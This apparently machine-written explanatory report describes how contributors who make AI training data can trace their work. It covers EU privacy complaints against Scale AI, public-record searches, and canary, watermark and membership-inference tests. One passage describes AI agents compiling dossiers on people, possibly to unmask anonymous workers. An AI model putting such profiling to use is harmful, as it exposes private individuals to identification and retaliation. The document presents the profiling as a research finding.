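Contributors who live in the EU do not face the same doubt about where the law applies. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one such Outlier worker. Two went to Austria's data protection authority and one each to the authorities of France, Italy and the Netherlands (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). A company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with one lead regulator. According to the complaints, Scale has no such office, so each worker could complain to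 the authority in their own country. The four authorities may therefore reach different conclusions about the same platform.

The complaints allege that Outlier runs advertising and analytics trackers while people work, makes them repeat face checks through the verification company Persona, and ignores requests for their data. Popular AI reports that four contributors asked for access to their data and received no answer. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the filings describe a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics services.

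If the allegations are true, Scale would also have to name the trackers' operators as recipients, and an advertising company may know which Outlier pages a contributor opened even though she cannot find out who ordered the work. But noyb's complaints are not mainly about clients or end uses. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports a related accusation that Outlier attracts contributors with false promises, but those promises were about flexible hours and good pay.

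Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate payment. In statements reported by EconoTimes and Popular AI, the company defends its monitoring but does not say whether it answered the access requests. The allegation that it didn't answer is the easiest to check, since a reply would leave an email or a letter. noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. No regulator has ruled, and noyb's announcement gives no date for a decision.

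If one of the authorities orders Scale to answer, Scale's reply could be the first real test of whether a large AI data vendor will tell a contributor who its clients are. Meanwhile, other contributors in the EU can complain to their national authority for free, and a nonprofit such as noyb can act for them.

### The proposal to narrow access

The EU may soon make such requests easier to refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under the proposal, companies could resist access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

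Under current law, by contrast, the Court of Justice held in October 2023 that a patient who wanted her dental records to sue her dentist did not have to give a reason and could have the first copy free. The moderators openly aimed to document working conditions with their requests to Teleperformance and Sama, and a company could contest such requests under the Commission's draft.

Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed changes to four past cases in which workers or regulators succeeded. In one, six Uber drivers asked how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and its rival Ola in a similar case, to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some automated decisions. The researchers conclude that drivers would find it harder to get the same result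 under the changes, because they might have to write narrower requests and challenge refusals before seeing any evidence. The institute works for trade unions and the study predicts how courts would read an unfinished text, but its basic point is sound, because the company holds the records a worker would need to prove that her request was justified.

A contributor who asks where her voice recording went would be less open than the drivers to an objection about the purpose of her request. She wants to know who has her data, which is a data protection purpose on any reading. A company might still argue that her real aim is to prepare a claim for breach of contract, as it would have been for Lehrman and Sage had they made such a request.

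Member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. This helps contributors, because a narrower definition could have prevented them from obtaining coded labels and ratings. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), argues that the position would weaken privacy overall, since it would also protect business secrets and allow more personal data to be used for training AI. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. The existing rules and court rulings apply until Parliament and the member states agree on a common text.

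### What the Platform Work Directive adds

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work on request, including work done entirely online, and it applies to work performed in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. It would appear to cover an Outlier contributor in Vienna, but it would not cover one in Nairobi.

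The directive gives nobody a general right to know who the client is. The nearest provision requires a platform to tell workers, without being asked, which of their actions its systems track, why, and who receives the resulting personal data. A client that sees contributors' screen captures or quality scores is one of those recipients. But the platform may be able to give only the client's category and not its name, because the wording is close to that of Article 15. The provision also does not require the platform to disclose what the finished labels will be used for.

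Two other parts of the directive could help indirectly. Platforms must give workers a private channel to contact one another, which would make it easier to compare notes, although the directive does not cancel NDAs. Countries must also presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts point to control by the platform. Employees in the EU are entitled to a written description of their work, and temporary agency workers are entitled to know the name of the company they are sent to. An AI client that only buys finished labels would probably not count as such a company, because it does not direct the people who make them.

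Directives take effect mainly through national laws. If a country has missed the deadline for passing its law, a contributor there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, so she should check her country's law first.

### Searching public records

People without a useful access right can still search documents that companies and governments have published for other reasons. Procurement databases are the best place to find military and police clients. USAspending, the US government's free database, lists federal contracts since late 2007 with the supplier, the agency, the amount and a short description. It also includes many subcontracts, which matter because a data vendor often works for a larger defence company, as Appen did on some of its military work. The EU publishes notices of larger public tenders on a site called TED, and the UK has its own site. Defense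 Department contracts appear on USAspending after a 90-day delay. Classified contracts do not appear, and neither do purchases by private clients, who buy most data for AI.

Rijo's article on the complaints notes that in May 2026 Scale announced an increase in the ceiling of its agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, from $100 million to $500 million. A ceiling is the most that an agency may order, so it does not show how much the agency has bought or whether anyone on Outlier did the work.

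Company filings sometimes name clients that are otherwise kept private. In January 2024, Appen, which is listed in Australia, told investors that Google was ending a contract that had brought in $82.8 million the previous year. An Appen rater working on Google's tasks could have learned the client's name from that announcement. Under US accounting rules, a listed company must disclose when one customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but it need not name the customer. Privately owned vendors publish much less, though their investors can be a clue to their clients. Meta, a reported customer of Scale, bought 49% of the company in 2025. However, a shareholder may not have ordered any of the tasks a contributor works on.

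Court dockets list the documents filed in each lawsuit, which can include contracts and emails that companies would not publish voluntarily. Lovo's lawyers identified the employee behind "User25199087" only because Lehrman and Sage had sued. Many American filings are free on the website CourtListener. A complaint contains one side's allegations, so the exhibits attached to it are usually better evidence, though judges sometimes seal the most revealing ones.

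In their papers, researchers often thank their funders and describe how they hired annotators. One such acknowledgement revealed OpenAI's support for FrontierMath. Contributors may be able to find the paper a dataset was made for by searching for the vendor's name with "annotators" and the language or type of task. Preprint sites usually keep earlier versions, so a reader can see when a funder's name first appeared. Contributors can also check the summaries of training data that model developers publish.

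AI agents can do much of this searching. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators on questions about consenting volunteers, at one eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers' median estimate of the time a person would need for the same work was 30 hours. The experiment did not cover companies, whose records are in different places. A contributor can reasonably ask an agent to find contracts and filings as long as she opens each document herself. A vendor could use the same methods to help identify an anonymous worker who has spoken to a reporter.

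### A sample search, in order

Suppose a contributor spent spring 2026 transcribing Somali telephone calls for an invented vendor, Harbour Speech, which refused to name its client. She could work through the records like this:

1. She writes down her dates, the language and the kind of audio, then finds the vendor's legal name, owner and former names in its terms and in a company register. Every later search depends on these names.
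2. She looks up each name on USAspending, including subcontracts. She finds one from January 2026, worth $90,000, in which a defence company bought "Somali conversational speech".
3. She reads the owner's annual report, which attributes 12% of revenue to "government customers" and names none.
4. She searches court dockets and finds a dispute over transcribers' wages. An exhibit lists the vendor's project codes, and one that matches hers began in February 2026.
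5. She searches for papers that mention Harbour Speech. One from a university thanks the vendor for 400 hours of Somali calls collected that spring, for research on captions.
6. She sends the vendor an access request, if she has that right, or otherwise a direct question that mentions the subcontract and asks whether her transcripts were delivered under it.

The dates and language in the subcontract fit her work closely, so without the paper she might have concluded that the defence company was her client. The paper shows that the vendor supplied similar data to at least one civilian customer and may have sold the same transcripts to both. She cannot use the project code to tell which of them received her transcripts, or whether both did, because the exhibit gives only a start date. She has good reason to suspect a military use and to decline more work until the vendor answers, but she does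 not yet have enough evidence to tell a newspaper that the army used her transcripts.

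## Testing whether a released model used the contribution

Records can show who bought a dataset, but they seldom show whether anyone trained a model on it. Once a product is on sale, a contributor can sometimes look for her own work in its output. Any such test can miss real use or indicate use that never happened. The chance of the second error is the test's false positive rate. Someone who wants to accuse a company needs a test with a low false positive rate and must be able to show how she calculated it.

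### Voices and faces

Listening is the simplest test, and it is how Lehrman and Sage found Lovo's clones after a podcast used one of them. A contributor who recorded speech can visit sites that sell synthetic voices and have the most likely matches read the sentences she recorded. Her friends are better judges than she is, because people hear their own voices partly through the bones of the head, as long as she plays them several voices and doesn't say which one she suspects. If most of them pick the same voice, it resembles hers, but they cannot tell whether the company used her recordings or hired someone who sounds like her.

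Speaker-verification software, which some banks use to check callers, scores how similar the voices in two recordings are. It turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then measures how close the two lists are. The user picks a threshold and treats any higher score as a match. The false match rate is how often recordings of two different people score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but the software then fails more often to match two recordings of the same person.

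Suppose a contributor compares her recording with all 500 voices in a company's catalogue, using a threshold with a 1% false match rate. Even if nobody has cloned her, she should expect about five matches (500 × 0.01). If the search returns six, she cannot tell whether any of them is her clone. At a threshold with a false match rate of 0.01%, she should expect only 0.05 false matches, so a match would be worth taking seriously. But the software would also miss more clones, because they are imperfect copies.

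The developer's published error rates may not apply to her search either. Developers usually measure them on recordings of real people, whereas a catalogue contains synthetic voices, many of them modelled on trained narrators with similar accents. She can get a more relevant figure by scoring the suspect voice against recordings of, say, 200 other speakers of her sex, age and accent. If three of them score as high as she does, the false match rate for voices like hers is about 1.5%. Repeating the comparison with new sentences adds little, because two similar voices will sound similar whatever the sentence. It is better evidence if the suspect voice reproduces an odd pronunciation of hers or a hum from her recording room. Such details can also show which recording the company used, which matters if she has audiobooks on sale that it could have used instead.

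The same arithmetic applies to someone comparing her photograph with a catalogue of generated presenters. Image generators can produce lookalikes by chance, so a scar or earring in the same place is stronger evidence than a high similarity score. If her photographs trained a system that recognises faces or sorts images, there may be no generated picture to compare.

People can sometimes prepare for such a test by marking their photographs before anyone trains on them. *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) describes a tool that blends a small, unusual pattern and some noise into a person's photographs. A model tends to memorise unusual items, so its confidence on the marked photographs later reveals that it trained on them. The tool identified the marked photographs in essentially every test without a false alarm when they made up between 0.005% and 0.1% of the training set, or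 50 to 1,000 photographs in a set of a million. The Toloka contributors who sold five pictures of their faces could not have marked enough. The experiments also covered only models that sort images into categories, and the tester needed similar photographs that she knew the developer had not used.

For speech, *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) hides a 32-bit code in recordings so that a speech generator trained on them reproduces it. Li, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three existing generators on marked clips and looked for the code in 100 new clips from each. With 100 marked clips in training, they found it in 99% and 100% of the output of two generators and 59% of the third's. With 500, the third figure rose to 96%. They found no false positives in unmarked output at either size, though with 100 clips the true rate could still be almost 3%. The mark carried over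 less well to a model that first converts speech into units from a fixed set. They recovered about 74% of the bits from its output, where guessing gives 50%, and only after strengthening the mark, which can harm the sound.

Marking resynthesises the whole recording, so a client that ordered natural speech would receive a slightly altered recording. A voice actor can reasonably mark the samples on her own website, but she would need the client's agreement to mark recordings it is paying for.

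### Why a low loss proves little

Most contributors supply text or judgements, so they have no voice or face to recognise in a chatbot. However, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so running it over an existing text gives a probability for each word that actually comes next. The loss measures how low those probabilities are on average, so text that the model predicts well has a low loss.

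Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so if a model has a very low loss on a chemist's worked solution, one possible explanation is that the developer trained it on her work. Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour to decide whether a particular item was in its training data.

The model may have a low loss on the chemist's solution without having trained on it, because a standard derivation in standard notation is easy to predict. To judge whether the loss is suspiciously low, she would need to know what it would have been if the developer had trained the same model without her work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can observe this for a large commercial model. The developer trained it once, on data it keeps secret, and training it again without one item would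 be prohibitively expensive. So nobody can say how often the test would wrongly implicate a developer.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing model. One is to compare the suspect text with text written after the developer stopped collecting data, which the released model cannot have seen. But newer articles mention newer events, so the test may only detect the difference in age. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this problem, but the test then works only for items from those few weeks. The developer may also have last collected that source months before the cut-off, in which case the model was trained on neither set of texts.

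An author could instead compare the model's loss on her published text with its loss on her unpublished drafts, but final versions are usually more polished, which can lower the loss. Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and was equally likely to pick Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because fan pages, reviews and news articles use the name.

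A newer approach tests the one available model on items similar to the suspect one to estimate how it would have behaved without training on that item. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 argument, tried this on 500 images across 64 small image classifiers. It beat the earlier method that also needs only one trained model. However, the researchers knew which images each model had trained on, and had given them wrong labels to make the models memorise them. The approach also assumes that a model behaves similarly on similar items. An outsider cannot check this for a commercial model, so the original objection still stands.

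### Canaries and the rank test

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for the missing comparison by having the data's owner make a random choice before she hands over the data. A canary is a randomly chosen, harmless string that she places in the data so she can test for it later.

Suppose the chemist's vendor lets her include a reference code in one of her solutions. She lists N = 10,000 codes of the same form, has a computer draw one at random, and puts it in the text. After the client releases its model, she measures the model's loss on each of the 10,000 codes in that position and ranks the codes from lowest loss to highest. If the model trained on her solution, her code should be near the top.

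The false positive rate follows from a short argument:

1. Assume that the model did not train on her solution, and that her choice of code influenced nothing else in its training data. The developer would then have produced the same model whichever code she drew.
2. The model's ranking of the 10,000 codes therefore does not depend on her draw.
3. At most k codes can hold ranks 1 to k.
4. Each code had the same chance, 1/N, of being drawn. The chance that hers is one of those k is therefore at most k/N.
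5. This is true of every model the developer might have trained, so she needs to know nothing about the training.

The randomness comes from her own draw, so the test works even though she cannot repeat the training. If her code ranks 40th out of 10,000, the false positive rate is at most 40/10,000, or 0.4%. As with clues in the tasks themselves, the probability that the developer used her work also depends on how likely that was before she ran the test, so a 0.4% false positive rate does not make it 99.6%.

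The false accusation rate also grows with the number of models she tests. Suppose she tests 20 models and would accuse any developer whose model ranks her code 40th or better. Each model that did not use her code has up to a 0.4% chance of ranking it that high, so the probability of at least one false accusation can be as high as 20 × 0.4% = 8%. If only one model shows a match, her report has to include the 19 that did not.

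| Worst rank she accepts, out of 10,000 | False positive rate, one model | False positive rate, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.01% | at most 0.2% |
| 5 | at most 0.05% | at most 1% |
| 40 | at most 0.4% | at most 8% |
| 500 | at most 5% | no useful limit |

Several canaries can produce strong evidence even if each leaves only a faint trace. Suppose she draws a separate code for each of 20 solutions. If the model trained on none of them, each code has at most an even chance of landing in the top half of its list. One top-half rank is therefore almost no evidence, but the probability that 17 or more codes land there is at most about 0.13%. Reporting only the best of the 20 would be misleading for the same reason as reporting only the best of 20 models.

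The calculation holds only if all the codes are of the same kind and a computer draws one at random, since a person may choose one that looks natural. She should send the list, the chosen code and the planned cut-off to a lawyer or another trusted person before delivering the work, so that nobody can say she chose them afterwards. The code must also not appear anywhere else, so she should not paste it into a public chatbot, because the provider might train a later model on the conversation.

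Many commercial services return text but not the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, so a contributor can instead ask the model to complete the solution and see whether it writes her code. If the model never trained on the code, the chance that it writes it in 50 attempts is at most 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, because it can produce at most 50 different codes. This version works on any chatbot, but it can detect training only if the model memorised the code well enough to write it out. Canaries could have helped check the promise not to train on FrontierMath's problems, since a hit would show that someone had broken it, though a miss would not show that OpenAI had kept it.

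### Reproduced text and watermarks

A contributor may not need a canary if a model repeats a long passage of her work word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate of this test as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If she tries 1,000 prompts and a million continuations are equally plausible, the rate is about 0.1%. She has to guess the number of continuations, but for two or three sentences of unpredictable prose it is so large that chance is not a serious explanation.

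They therefore recommend looking for passages of about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) with unpredictable wording, and using short prompts that do not contain the answer. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is not evidence that it trained on a particular text. Solving the chemist's problem by the usual method isn't evidence either, since a good model would do that anyway. Repeating her unusual notation along with a slip in her third line would be much stronger evidence. A correct summary is weak evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's summaries of their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

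Paid expert work usually enters a model late in training, in the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes extracting data from this stage, including example answers and reinforcement learning data, from models that anyone can download. Extraction is therefore a realistic test for people who write problems and solutions. A failed extraction is much less informative than a successful one, because a company can filter its chatbot's output and a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

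A watermark spreads a mark over many words instead of putting it in one string. In the common version, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and software writes or rewrites the text to favour green words. Anyone with the key can count them. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green words, where about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. A model trained on watermarked text tends to favour green words in its own writing, and researchers have detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

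A vendor could reach that 5%, but most contributors could not. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) presents a method that needs only a model's answers, not its probabilities. It gave strong detections after fine-tuning across four datasets and three model families, even when only about half of the data was watermarked. It works poorly when answers are short or leave little choice of words, which rules out much labelling and many exam-style questions. A company can also watermark its chatbot's output to catch competitors who train on it, and *TextSeal* (2026) tests this for written-out reasoning. Models trained on the marked reasoning improved about as much as those trained on unmarked text, so a developer might not notice the mark from the model's results.

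Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put a mark into ratings, even though ratings contain no text. An AI evaluator graded everything a second model wrote during training on a scale of 0 to 100, and added or subtracted five points according to a hidden list of preferences, such as a style of quotation mark or one of two ways to solve a programming problem. The trained model picked up these preferences without seeing any examples written by the evaluator. A test for the mark detected all eight marked models and none of 40 unrelated ones. Further training aimed at removing the mark greatly weakened it.

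The result depends on one evaluator scoring every training answer by the same hidden rule. A person who rates chatbot answers is one of many, and the developer trains a single reward model on all their choices. To apply the same rule, she would also have to mark down answers that use the wrong kind of quotation mark, which her instructions almost certainly forbid.

### How often the tests find a real use

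A test with a low false positive rate may still detect very little. The best measurement so far uses OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which the model processes it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training after adding one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. They compared the result with the institute's original run, which was identical apart from these insertions, a comparison nobody can make for a commercial model.

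Training slightly but consistently raised the model's probabilities for documents inserted once, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But at a 1% false positive rate, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined score caught 8.8%. Tests without a comparison model caught at most 1.6%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. If only one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the main test flagged would not have been in it.

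Repetition makes text much easier to detect. In a smaller set of scientific papers, the test caught 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. Developers may well train on a small, expensive set of expert solutions several times, which would leave a stronger trace than a page from the web. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52% of short question-and-answer posts but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. After the model was turned into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

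Testing many documents together works much better than testing one. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the use in 80% of attempts, at a 5% false positive rate. With only an earlier published version of the model to compare against, it took 87 pairs. A chemist with 40 problems falls between these figures. A commercial developer would probably not give her even an earlier version.

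Poorly chosen comparison texts can invalidate a test on a collection. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had not inserted into the training data against unused forum posts, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on other papers like them. A chemist would therefore have to compare her problems with other people's unused chemistry problems of the same style and difficulty, which may be hard to get.

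Nik Khah's *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reached a similarly discouraging result for single sentences. Khah used a public index to count how often sentences from six classic novels appeared in a model's training data. He tested whether the model's loss could separate them from sentences absent from that data, mostly copies with one word changed. Given one sentence of each kind, the test picked the one from the training data 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. It reached 83% only for famous lines, typically with more than a thousand copies, which a model might predict well because they are famous. Comparing the same lines with newly written prose raised the score to 94% for the same model.

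There is less evidence on how well canaries work in large models. In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) reports simulated detection rates between 33% and 78% at a 5% false positive rate, depending on the size of the model and how much of the text carried canaries. He estimated from earlier studies how far a canary would shift a model's probabilities and trained no models himself, so the rates depend on the accuracy of that estimate. Banaei and colleagues did insert some random text into a real training run, but its scores varied so much between runs that they left it out of their main results. A contributor therefore cannot predict how likely her canary is to be detected, though the k/N limit still holds because it depends only on the draw.

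### What fails in paid work

The tests suit people who deliver long recordings or original writing. A rater who chooses between two answers cannot put a useful canary in a single click, because N is 2 and the false positive rate cannot go below 50%. She could reach 1% only by choosing at random in at least seven of her ratings, which would make those ratings worthless to the client. Each of them would also have to leave a visible trace in the finished model. People who draw boxes or transcribe speech have little more freedom, because the picture or recording largely determines the right answer.

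A contributor who writes free text can include a canary, but this may breach the task's terms. The client is paying for clean data, and a reviewer who finds a meaningless string may reject the work or report her, and she may lose her account. The vendor could also use a hidden canary to discredit her if she complained later. She should therefore first ask whether she may put a reference code in each item. The vendor might agree, since the codes would also help it trace leaks.

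A less intrusive method uses only ordinary wording. The contributor writes two equally good versions of each solution, tosses a coin to choose which one to deliver, and keeps the other. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes published methods that similarly compare a model's behaviour on paraphrases that an author released and on others that she kept private. If the model trained on neither version, the delivered one should have the lower loss in about half the pairs. The chance that it does so in 28 or more of 40 pairs is about 0.8%.

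The contributor has to write both versions of a solution before tossing the coin that decides which one she delivers. Nik Khah found that models preferred the original sentence to a copy with one word changed in more than 90% of pairs, by the same margin whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times. The preference came from the author's choice of words, not from memorization. Someone who delivers her best version and quickly writes the other afterwards would get the same misleading result. Even done properly, this method will often find nothing, because each solution leaves only a small trace and the two versions are so similar that training on one also makes the other more likely.

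Confidentiality rules can also make the test harder to run. Outlier's ban on keeping project material outside its platform would cover the text the contributor needs, including a version she never delivered. Typing confidential work into another company's chatbot may also break an NDA. In the EU, she may be able to recover her own writing later through an access request, though the vendor could object to how she uses it.

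A contributor may not know which model to test. The client may use her work in an internal system it never releases, or in one of a dozen models sold under different names. Each additional model she tests raises the chance of a false positive, so if she has identified the likely client through public records, she can test just one or two models and trust the result more.

A negative result almost never shows that a developer left her work out. *Training Witnesses* (2026) explains that statistical tests of training data can usually show only that a developer used an item. Proving that the developer did not use it takes evidence from the training run, which outsiders do not have.

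If the vendor told the chemist that her problems were only for testing, a positive canary result can show that the model trained on them, but not what anyone promised her. To show that someone misrepresented the purpose, she still needs the messages she saved and some evidence of what the client intended when it ordered the problems.

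## What those who buy data can disclose, and how it can be checked

Testing a released model cannot show what the client intended when it ordered the data, but the client knew and could have told contributors in writing. Several voluntary schemes and two recent laws now encourage or require developers to publish information about their data. A disclosure is useful to a contributor only if she receives it before she delivers the work and someone other than its writer checks it.

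### Notices and opt-outs at the task

The best place to disclose a purpose is the page where a contributor accepts the job. The vendor in the invented "fitness apps" case, whose client was really building software to recognise people by their walk, could have written:

> Our client makes security systems for buildings. It will use these videos to train software that recognises people by the way they walk. The client told us this in writing. It is not allowed to sell the videos. We cannot name the client before March 2027.

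Everyone who opens the job would see this notice, including people who never ask questions for fear of losing work. It also separates what the client said from what the vendor assumes. Epoch AI has promised to give mathematicians similar notice of industry funding before they take part.

A false notice looks the same to a contributor as a true one, so somebody has to compare it with the client's order. Reporters have seldom obtained both documents, but the vendor has them and could let an outside auditor, bound by an NDA, compare them for a random sample of jobs each month. An auditor who checks 50 jobs out of 1,000 will probably miss a single false notice, but if 10% of the notices are false, the chance of missing them all is about 0.5%.

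Notices work less well for tasks that pay a few cents, because a contributor who does 300 tasks a day won't read a notice for each one. An opt-out like the one Kauffman proposed for weapons and surveillance projects suits that work better. A contributor ticks the uses she objects to, clients mark which uses apply to their jobs, and the platform hides the matching jobs from her.

Deciding what a client should mark is the hard part, because the tasks alone often don't determine the answer. The client would have to answer for its planned customers and for every use its contract allows, and it needs a "we don't know" option besides yes and no. Counting "we don't know" as yes protects contributors who opt out and gives vendors a reason to ask, whereas counting it as no lets a vendor that never asks its client show the job to everyone.

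An opt-out can also reveal which projects are military, because two contributors, one with the box ticked and one without, can compare their job lists and see which jobs the platform has hidden. Ticking the box may also reveal a contributor's politics, so the platform should use that choice only for matching and never pass it to clients. Opting out also reduces a contributor's income, slightly on a site with plenty of other work but severely on one where most of the jobs are for a single client.

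### Documentation that contributors rarely see

Other disclosures accompany the finished dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions, as an electronic component comes with a sheet of its properties. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, who paid for it, how much the workers earned, and whether people consented and can withdraw consent. The creators write the answers, mainly for other developers deciding whether to use the data.

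*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed list for crowdsourced labelling. A dataset's developer records the exact instructions, the risks and whether annotators knew of them beforehand. The developer also states whether annotators were told how the data would be released, whether they will hear about later changes and how they can withdraw their data. An honest answer about the instructions would preserve the wording that contributors saw, and most of the documented cases lack that wording. The paper also advises developers to consider how much to tell annotators in advance, so that annotators can make an informed decision about any risks.

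These lists prompt developers to think about consent while they can still change the job. But nobody checks the answers with the annotators, and a developer can complete a list without having told them anything. *CrowdWorkSheets* includes no direct question about what annotators were told about the end use.

A completed datasheet can contain very little information, as one from 2024 shows. *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (Krojer, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2024) describes AURORA, a dataset built to teach a model to edit pictures on request. Seven Mechanical Turk workers described the change between pairs of video frames for $0.22 a pair. The researchers wrote in the datasheet that the workers "implicitly agreed to various uses" through Mechanical Turk's terms of service. The person who filled it in was not sure whether that agreement let workers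 revoke their consent, and answered "Unsure" when asked which tasks the dataset should not be used for. No ethics board reviewed the collection.

The researchers did not treat the workers badly. They estimated the pay at well above $10 an hour, exchanged detailed emails with the workers, and asked them to imagine giving instructions to an AI editing model, so the workers had a fair idea of the purpose. The researchers could have recorded this in the datasheet, but relied instead on general terms that gave clients ownership of the work. Those terms don't show what these seven people understood. The researchers then released the data under a licence that permits any use, including commercial use.

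The people in the videos are in a weaker position. AURORA reuses frames from two collections of videos that earlier research teams paid crowdworkers to film of themselves doing everyday things at home. Krojer and colleagues found no discussion of privacy or consent in the paper on the first collection, and they assumed that participants in the second knew their videos would go into a public research dataset. They acknowledge that people in the first collection might be identifiable, but the datasheet's answers about notice and consent cover only the Mechanical Turk workers. Nobody seems to have checked the datasheet's simpler answers either. It gives the size of the dataset as 399,000 examples, while the paper gives 289,000, which matches the sum of the dataset's four parts.

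### Provenance standards and sourcing guidelines

A provenance record accompanies a dataset and gives its origin, terms and permitted uses. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, published standards for such records in 2024. The standards contain 22 fields, including the intended use, the licence and where a buyer can find the consent documents. These fields would let a client check what it is buying from a vendor. Contributors do not receive the record, but they would benefit indirectly, because a vendor that has to point to consent documents must have some.

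Companies can sign records so that later changes are easier to detect. A digital signature is a code that a company computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which company signed the document and that it hasn't changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, uses signatures to attach a history to individual images, videos and sound files. A voice actor could deliver recordings with a signed statement that they are not for AI training.

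A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. Lovo could have signed "test scripts for radio ads", and the signature would have been valid. With it, though, the actors would not have needed a lawsuit to learn who was behind the account. Signed histories are also easy to lose, because many websites remove attached information when someone uploads a file, and a model trains just as well on the file without it.

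Industry guidelines on buying data work deal mostly with pay and conditions. The best known come from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies. It tried them out with Google's DeepMind in 2022. The five main recommendations are to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, give tested instructions and communicate regularly. A client can follow all five without telling anyone what it is building. Companies apply the guidelines themselves, so contributors cannot easily tell whether their client follows them.

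### What the European and Californian laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights.

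OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much a contributor can learn from a completed form. It has headings for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data, but none for paid human work. OpenAI covers that in two sentences under "Other sources of data", saying that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks and that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work. OpenAI names its web crawler and three of its own models that generated synthetic data, but no vendors.

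A contributor who recorded speech also could not tell from the form whether her recordings might be included. OpenAI's general description of the audio it used mentions only publicly available material, but further down it lists audio among the private datasets it obtained from third parties. The timing also limits what she can do, because OpenAI dated the summary 2 September 2026, a day before the model went on sale in the EU and nearly four weeks after the latest date it gives for collecting training data.

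Article 10 of the AI Act deals more directly with purpose. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and hiring. Developers of these systems must have data practices that address where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Software that recognises people by their walk as they enter a building would probably count as high-risk, so its developer would have to find out what the people in the videos had been told, or at least why the vendor had collected the videos. If the vendor's page had said the videos were for fitness apps, the developer would find that hard to explain.

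However, contributors do not see this documentation, which the developer keeps in case the authorities ask for it. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them, until December 2027 for most high-risk systems. The limit on using data for a purpose other than the original one comes from the GDPR, not Article 10. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people the purpose when it collects their data and tell them again before using the data for something else.

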